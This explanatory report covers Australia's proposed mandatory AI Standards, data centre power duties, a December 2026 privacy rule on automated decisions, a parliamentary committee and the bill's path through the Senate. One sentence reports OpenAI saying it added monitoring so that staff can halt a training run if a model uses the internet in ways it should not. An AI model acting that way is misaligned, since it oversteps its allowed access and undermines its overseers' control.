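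A data centre operator already needed planning approval and a grid connection. Critical infrastructure law can also require operators that hold important data to manage security risks. The Data Centre Expectations of March 2026 added requests that operators support new power supply and save water, but the only sanction for ignoring them was lower priority in federal assessments.

For this operator, the Standards would turn guidance into law more directly than for any of the other three firms. The operator would have to underwrite enough new wind or solar power to match its yearly consumption, and pay for firming as well. Under the thresholds in the September consultation paper, a 100 MW site would have only the baseline duties, while a 101 MW site would also have the community and workforce duties.

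If the operator rents out its data halls, the law or the lease will have to specify who signs the power contracts. White & Case names the division of obligations between data centre developers and their large cloud tenants as one of the issues for its clients. An operator that bears the duty will probably try to recover the cost through rent. Tenants could then pass some of that cost on to businesses that buy cloud services, including firms with no duties under the Standards.

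### A bank that uses AI to approve loans

The National AI Centre uses a home loan decision to illustrate how an AI system's purpose can raise its risk, because the decision significantly affects a person who may find it hard to contest. It advises organisations to test such a system and give people a way to challenge the outcome. This advice is voluntary, but a bank using AI for lending must still comply with discrimination law and the conditions of its credit licence.

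The guardrails would have made such tests and challenges compulsory if a home loan counted as high-risk, but none of the duties announced under the Standards would do so.

Law firms differed on how the change would affect companies that only deploy AI. Gadens (2026) advised the day after the July speech that "organisations deploying AI tools" should prepare for a mandatory national framework. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, wrote in November that these companies were not the main target and would stay under general law. The announced duties support Mills' view. Gadens' advice was still a reasonable precaution, since the government widened the plan in November, although it added duties for developers and none for banks.

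A bank that adapts a frontier model for its own use is harder to classify. The 2024 paper counted anyone who adapts a model as a developer. EconoTimes reports that the government now describes frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The bill will have to specify whether a bank that retrains one of these models on its loan records counts as a frontier developer or only as a user.

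### The privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026

The bank does get one new duty in December 2026, but it comes from privacy law. Parliament passed the rule in 2024, before Albanese announced the Standards, and it will take effect whatever happens to the Standards bill. The duty covers any computer program, including simple fixed-rule programs that involve no AI.

The privacy regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). According to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), the rule applies when three conditions are met:

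1. The organisation has arranged for a program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

Lending software will usually meet all three conditions. The bank cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off each decision, because a program that recommends a decision to a human can also count. The rule covers approvals as well as refusals. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision-making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that it applies to every such decision from 10 December, even if the bank collected the information earlier.

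The bank must then add three things to its privacy policy: the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decision they make alone, and the kinds they help people make. It might write that it uses applicants' income, employment history and address in a program that recommends whether to approve home loans. It doesn't have to say how the program weighs these facts or whether anyone has tested it for bias.

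In the OAIC's research, 89% of Australians said they should have the right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their information. The new rule gives them less than that, because it does not require the bank to notify an applicant, answer questions about the program or reconsider the decision. The OAIC calls the rule less onerous than one in Western Australia. Since July 2026, organisations covered by that state's privacy law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the process on request and let them ask for human intervention.

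Even so, the disclosure could help someone use another law. For example, the woman who was refused a home loan because she had spent two years caring for a child could learn from the policy that a program uses employment history. That would give her a reason to suspect discrimination and complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission. She would still have to find the policy and work out the connection herself.

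Compliance may also be patchy. In October 2025 the OAIC examined 23 federal agencies that were legally authorised to automate decisions and already had to publish information about how they make them. Only 17% disclosed that they used automation. The OAIC could not tell whether another 74% did, and some of those may not have. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* reports that the regulator has since begun reviewing privacy policies, with penalties of up to $66,000 for organisations that fail the transparency requirements. Mills gives a maximum of $50 million for serious and repeated privacy breaches, but omitting a paragraph from a privacy policy is unlikely to attract a fine that large.

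### A small firm with a customer chatbot

A shop with a turnover of $2 million might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The National AI Centre wrote the short version of its voluntary guidance for businesses like this one. In the longer version, the Centre rates a chatbot as low-risk if it answers simple questions during business hours, when an employee can monitor it. The risk grows if the chatbot works around the clock without supervision and takes on more complex questions.

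General law gives the shop less choice. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the shop never refunds faulty goods, the shop may have broken consumer law, just as if an employee had said it. The National AI Centre warns that not telling customers they are dealing with AI can sometimes be misleading too. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

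The shop's use of a chatbot would probably not have counted as high-risk under the guardrails. But most such chatbots run on general-purpose models, and the 2024 paper proposed to cover all of those models. The model's developer would have had to do most of the compliance work, and the shop's share would have depended on how the final law divided the duties. None of the duties announced under the Standards would apply to the shop.

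The December privacy rule will probably not apply to it either. The Privacy Act generally covers businesses with a turnover above $3 million, although some smaller ones must also comply. Even in a larger business, a chatbot that gives opening hours wouldn't be making a decision that significantly affects anyone. If the chatbot decided which customers could buy on credit, the business might have to disclose that.

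### Whether the guidance still applies

The Guidance for AI Adoption is still the government's advice, but nobody has ever been legally required to follow it. It replaced the 2024 standard, as Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) told clients. Albanese did not withdraw it when he announced the Standards, and in late November 2026 Mills still presented it as the updated version of the government's practical advice. A company that built its policies around the ten guardrails doesn't need to start again, because the National AI Centre carried all the old practices into the longer version of the guidance and published a table matching the two.

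Even voluntary guidance can have legal effects. A bank could write the six practices into its contract with a software supplier, which would then have to follow them. And if a company's poorly supervised AI system injured someone, a court might consider the government's guidance when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

For most companies, though, following the guidance depends on goodwill, and some evidence suggests that goodwill is not enough. In a 2025 survey cited by the National AI Centre, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. The survey came out before the new guidance, so it doesn't show whether its shorter, simpler advice works better.

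### Whether Australia reversed course

In July, the law firm White & Case and the academic Matulionyte drew almost opposite conclusions from Albanese's speech. White & Case told clients that the speech reversed the government's reliance on voluntary instruments and existing law, and inferred that the government had concluded that AI "requires purpose-built regulation". Matulionyte wrote on the day of the speech that Australia had decided against "hard regulation (such as mandatory AI guardrails)" and would rely on "softer standards" and national coordination.

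White & Case bases its view on the form of Albanese's plan. He promised legislation, called the framework "mandatory" and set up an office to design it, seven months after the National AI Plan had relied on existing law. But in July he attached duties only to data centres and the use of creative work, so his plan was weak evidence of a change of mind about AI in general. The firm could have cited the release in which Albanese and two other ministers promised a simpler way to verify compliance with "energy, water, safety and other requirements", although they did not say what the safety requirements would be.

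Matulionyte's view is based on what the plan left out. The phrase "softer standards" doesn't fit the data centre rules, which the same article describes as a new legal obligation. It makes more sense if "hard regulation" means rules for AI systems themselves, as the example of the guardrails suggests. In that sense Matulionyte was right in July, because Albanese had not proposed any duty to make AI systems safe or fair. Matulionyte also saw the plan as part of an international trend, citing the EU's delays to its AI Act and Japan's voluntary guidance.

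The November announcement strengthened White & Case's view, but only for frontier developers. A law that requires them to control their models, open them to testing and report incidents, and gives a regulator the power to penalise them, would be hard regulation of AI by any ordinary definition. Matulionyte's description still fits the bank and the shop.

The size of the reversal also depends on the starting point. The government has changed its mind since December 2025 about whether AI needs its own legislation, but it has only partly returned to its position of September 2024, when it was proposing binding duties for anyone who used AI in high-risk settings. Baker McKenzie wrote after the July announcements that purpose-built AI regulation was "back on the horizon", which describes the history better than "reversal" because the government had already proposed such regulation once and dropped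 it.

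## The timetable to a 2027 bill

The duties ministers have announced will not bind any company until Parliament passes a law, and by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. It had also given two different timetables. In his speech of 15 July, Albanese said the government would "aim to bring the legislation to Parliament early next year". In a release the same day, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said they expected the Standards "to be legislated early next year", which normally means passed by Parliament.

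The speech is the safer guide to the timetable. Parliament usually returns from its summer break in February, so both houses would have to pass a long bill within a few sitting weeks for it to become law by the end of March. On 10 November, EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the frontier safety legislation.

| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
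| 15 July 2026 | Albanese announces the Standards and sets up the Office of AI | Done |
| 20 August | Both houses appoint the Joint Select Committee | Done |
| 26 August | National Cabinet backs consistent data centre standards | Done, with energy rules unsettled |
| September | Prime Minister's department publishes a consultation paper | Done |
| 10 November | Albanese announces six safety duties and a regulator | Promised; both need a law |
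| 24 November | Joint Select Committee delivers its final report | Done |
| No date | Government responds to the committee | Expected |
| No date | Government publishes a draft bill for comment | Possible |
| Early 2027 | Minister introduces the bill | Promised as an aim |
| No date | Parliament passes the bill and the duties start | Expected |

Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reports that the consultation paper covered data centres and also proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting. Neely, a consultant, wrote on 25 November that Australia was getting "a series of AI obligations, each on its own timetable", and warned company boards that such a regime "never feels urgent" because each measure looks narrow. By then the government had released draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care. For the Standards,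 Neely mentioned only the consultation paper, and no draft bill seems to have appeared since.

### Between a bill and a fine

A minister introduces a bill by presenting it to one of the two houses, usually the House of Representatives. This changes nobody's obligations. Both houses then have to agree on the same text, so a bill that the Senate amends goes back to the House. Once they agree, the Governor-General gives assent and the bill becomes an Act. An Act starts on the date it names, or 28 days after assent if it names none, and Parliament often gives companies longer to prepare for particular duties. After a duty starts, the regulator still has to find a breach, investigate it and, for a large fine, usually persuade a court to impose it.

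The gaps between these stages varied a lot for three recent laws on technology:

| Law | Government commits to it | Parliament passes it | Main duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on social media accounts for under-16s | September 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 |
| Privacy rule on automated decisions | September 2023 | November 2024 | December 2026 |
| Digital duty of care | November 2024 | November 2026 | About November 2027 |

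In all three cases, companies had at least a year between the law passing and the main duty starting. If a minister introduced the Standards bill in March 2027 and Parliament took three to six months to pass it, it would pass between June and September. With one to two years' notice, the main duties would start between mid-2028 and late 2029. This is a rough estimate, and Parliament can work faster. It passed the digital duty of care 11 weeks after the government published the draft.

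The duties need not all start at the same time. A frontier developer could begin reporting incidents within weeks, since reporting mainly requires staff and a procedure, but a data centre operator needs much longer to sign a contract with a wind farm that hasn't been built yet.

### The Joint Select Committee

Parliament held its own inquiry while officials worked on the Standards. The Coalition proposed the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the government agreed to support it, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Clayton Utz explain in *From patchwork to playbook*. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), three opposition frontbenchers, welcomed the government's support in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* and said it was Parliament's responsibility "to develop a national response".

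Webb and colleagues counted 13 areas in the terms of reference, including national security, productivity, living standards, copyright, the adequacy of existing laws and "data sovereignty", meaning control over where Australian data is kept and who can access it. The lawyers expected the committee to consider whether higher-risk uses of AI needed mandatory guardrails after all. At the same time, a Senate committee and a New South Wales committee were examining data centres, and South Australia had announced a royal commission on AI.

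The committee had to report by 30 November, a little over three months after its appointment. A Senate committee on AI had taken about eight months in 2024. A petitioner on the campaign site GetUp complained that the public had only 16 working days for submissions, and that Labor and the Coalition dominated the committee, with Kate Chaney as its only independent. The complaint about time was fair because a submission might have to address many subjects. The petitioner also thought it "very likely" that the two major parties had already decided the findings, but offered no evidence except the timetable.

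Critics also thought the committee was too gentle with AI companies. The day after OpenAI's Jason Kwon gave evidence on 6 October, Toby Walsh wrote in the Guardian that it was disappointing members hadn't asked Kwon "a few harder questions". Darcie Newland asked in The Point's *AI Select Committee* whether the inquiry was scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". When Walsh appeared on 21 October, Senator Jonno Duniam demanded to know why Walsh hadn't given the committee the tough questions he thought it should have asked, according to Brookes (2026) in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

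Duniam's complaint was weak, since preparing questions is the committee's job. The hearing was still useful because Kwon said, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI would support a mandatory system for reporting incidents like the Medicare breach. His statement makes it harder for the company to oppose that part of the bill later. He also said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't.

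### The dispute over the letter

The committee sent Albanese its early advice on the night of 12 October. The letter was more than six pages long and covered safety, infrastructure and copyright. Among other things, the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to let companies train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them.

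Senator David Pocock then complained that the Prime Minister's office had seen the letter before the Prime Minister officially received it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock said the committee was "being used to serve a political purpose". Duniam and the committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, insisted that it was working independently. Briskey said members had agreed on the letter, though not all agreed with the overall approach.

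The marked-up copy is good evidence that the office commented on advice meant to be independent of it, but it doesn't show that the comments changed anything. Pocock said the chair had no time to consider changes, which suggests that the adviser's suggestions may have had little effect on the text. Comparing the draft with the final letter would settle that. In Pocock's view the contact was improper either way, because a committee that checks its advice with the government first may avoid recommending what the government won't accept.

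### The final report and the dissent

The committee delivered its final report on 24 November, six days early. It made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It supported an AI safety regulator, national standards for data centres and payment for creators. Albanese had announced the regulator two weeks earlier, so the committee's support for it added no new policy, but it did involve the Coalition in the idea.

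The committee also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. In October it had suggested that such a body could quickly review new regulation. That would be useful if the bill lets a minister or regulator update the rules without a new Act, because somebody in Parliament would be following the changes.

The recommendations on everyday uses of AI seem to have been milder. The committee had heard that workers often feel managers impose AI on them, and it asked the government only to encourage earlier consultation. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, Jo Gaines of the software company Asana said the committee had called for a "risk-based framework" built on transparency, accountability and human oversight. This sounds like the abandoned guardrails, but she did not say whether the framework would be binding.

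Most of the industry reaction in the same article was favourable. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress supported giving the Australian Signals Directorate early access to frontier models, but said the head start "only counts if it reaches the businesses being attacked". The committee's advice for small firms was mostly about productivity, although attackers often use small suppliers to get into larger organisations.

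Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. If GetUp was right that Chaney was the only independent member, Pocock may have taken part without a vote, as joint committees often allow. *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, summarises his demands. He wanted no new data centre approvals until strict rules were in place, a ban on gas as a primary power source, and a 5% levy on data centre revenue. He also wanted the rules to apply to data centres already operating or under construction.

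Covering existing centres would remove the advantage of getting approval early, but it would also change the costs of projects that investors have already financed, so the government is likely to resist it. The pause would block all approvals for more than a year if "in place" means that the duties have started and they start in 2028 or later.

None of the recommendations binds the government. The Senate expects a response to committee reports within three months, which in this case would be late February 2027, about when the bill is due. But the earlier Senate committee on AI delivered its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) did not table its response until 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later. Ministers can introduce a bill without responding first, so the committee might not learn their view of its advice until the bill appears.

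### What the government still has to settle

Ministers have to decide what a bill should do before the Office of Parliamentary Counsel can draft it. They still need to define a frontier model, set the penalties, choose who checks a data centre's power contracts, and decide whether copyright belongs in the same bill. Officials have the least time for the safety duties, which Albanese announced in November. A February bill would give them about three months, including Christmas, to turn six short descriptions into legal duties and design a regulator to enforce them.

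The government could publish an exposure draft, the full text of a proposed law, for public comment before a minister introduces the bill. It has done this for the separate Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026. The Attorney-General's Department asked in *Privacy Reform* how the measures "might operate in practice" and took submissions until 18 September. It also said the bill was subject to further consideration by the government, so an exposure draft doesn't commit ministers to a text.

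An exposure draft would suit the Standards because so much depends on definitions. A data centre developer would need to read a clause in a bill, rather than a speech, to know whether adjacent sites of 29 MW and 31 MW count as one site or two. If officials allowed four weeks for comments and another four to revise the text, a draft released in February would become a bill in April at the earliest. The government could save that time by sending the finished bill to a Senate committee instead, but changes are harder to make once ministers have defended a text in public.

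Albanese also promised to consult the states and Australia's trading partners. Trading partners cannot veto the bill, but the government would rather hear any American objection to the safety and copyright duties before it introduces the bill than during the Senate debate. Consulting the states matters more, because National Cabinet's August agreement did not settle how the energy rules would differ between them.

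### The votes in Parliament

The House of Representatives should be easy. Labor won 94 of its 150 seats in 2025.

The Senate has 76 members and a tied vote fails, so a bill needs 39 votes if every senator votes. When the current Senate first met in July 2025, Labor had 29 senators, the Coalition 27, the Greens 10 and One Nation 4, with 6 others. One or two defections would change these totals but not Labor's basic options. Labor can pass a bill with the Coalition, or with the Greens if every Labor and Greens senator supports it. Without either, it would need all ten remaining senators, from Pauline Hanson on the right to Lidia Thorpe on the left.

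Neither the Coalition nor the Greens has seen the bill or said how it will vote, but their statements suggest that Labor might need different partners for different parts. Both could support the frontier safety duties. Coalition members helped to write the committee's advice in favour of outside safety checks, and in July the Greens asked for a regulator with statutory powers. On power for data centres, the Coalition's leader, Angus Taylor, has objected to rules that aren't technology neutral, so the Greens look like the more likely partner, probably in return for stricter limits on gas. Both parties have attacked the leaked copyright proposals.

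Labor therefore has a reason to split the legislation into more than one bill. A single bill would need a partner that accepts everything in it. If Labor introduced three, it could pass the safety duties with the Coalition and the power duties with the Greens, and leave copyright until it has a scheme that one of them supports. But separate bills would undercut Albanese's claim to a "single, national framework", and the Coalition's early cooperation on AI does not guarantee its support, since it ended up voting against the digital duty of care.

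Pocock's levy would probably need its own bill. Under the Constitution, a law that imposes a tax can deal only with taxation, and it can't start in the Senate. A levy of 5% of revenue would almost certainly count as a tax, so senators couldn't amend the Standards bill to include it. They could refuse to pass the Standards until the government introduced a levy, but Pocock has only one vote and would need other senators to join him.

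The Senate will still have some control after the bill passes. If the Act leaves thresholds or technical standards to a minister or regulator, those rules will normally go before both houses, and either house can strike them out. A senator usually has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to do so. The Coalition and the Greens together had 37 votes in July 2025, so they would need two more to pass the motion if every other senator opposed it. An operator that signs a power contract under a new rule therefore takes a small risk that the rule will be struck out.

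### Which powers the federal Parliament could use

The federal Parliament can make laws only on subjects listed in the Constitution, though one law can rest on several of them. The Constitution gives it no general power over electricity, water or land use.

| Power | What it could support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Duties on companies that own data centres or develop models | Does not cover a centre that a state department runs itself |
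| Communications | Rules for AI services that people use online | Little help with water or land |
| Overseas and interstate trade | Conditions on AI services sold across borders | Cannot restrict the states' reasonable use of rivers for irrigation or conservation |
| External affairs | Laws that carry out treaties, such as the Paris climate agreement | The law has to fit the treaty |
| Copyright | New licences, exceptions and penalties | Owners must get "just terms" if the law takes their property |

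The bill would rely mainly on the corporations power, which covers foreign companies and Australian companies that trade, and so would include AirTrunk, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the High Court's reasoning in the 2006 workplace case, Parliament should also be able to regulate how a company buys electricity, even if its data centre is in a state that objects. A valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, so a Queensland Act could not excuse data centres from a federal duty to pay for new wind power.

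The federal Parliament can regulate the companies, but it probably can't make state and local planning officials apply a federal standard unless the state agrees. It also can't pass a law that seriously interferes with a state's ability to govern itself. A federal law could stop a company from opening a data centre that fails the standard, but a state could still refuse to approve one that meets it.

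Electricity is more complicated because the national market's rules do not come from a federal Act. The AEMC's rules get their force from the National Electricity Law, which South Australia's parliament passed and the other participating states apply as their own. Federal legislation could support the duty to hand over renewable certificates, because the certificate scheme is federal. The plan for reliable power contracts and the sharing of connection costs depend more on market rules, so they could start on a different date from the rest of the Standards.

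The states could remove most doubts by referring powers to the federal Parliament. They did this in 2001, after High Court decisions weakened the national scheme for company law. But each referral needs an Act of a state parliament, and Queensland is unlikely to give the federal government more power over energy while it disputes how the federal government would use that power.

### What could delay the bill

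Copyright is the most likely cause of a long delay if the government keeps it in the same bill, because it is the only part for which the government has no obvious partner in the Senate.

The arrangement with the states is the next most likely cause of delay. If ministers write an exemption for Queensland into the Act, the Victorian government may ask why its operators should pay more. If ministers leave the exemption to later rules, the bill can pass sooner, but investors will wait longer to learn what a site in each state would cost.

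A new regulator also needs money and staff. The federal budget normally comes in May, and a regulator first funded then could hardly supervise frontier developers before the second half of 2027. The AI Safety Institute could begin some of the testing earlier, but Parliament might still pass the safety duties well before anyone is ready to enforce them.

The next election limits how far the timetable can slip. If voters choose both houses together, as usual, the election is due by about May 2028. Any bill that Parliament hasn't passed by the time the government calls the election will lapse, and a new government would have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passes in 2027, some of its duties may not start until after the election, so a different government could delay or repeal them before any company had to comply.
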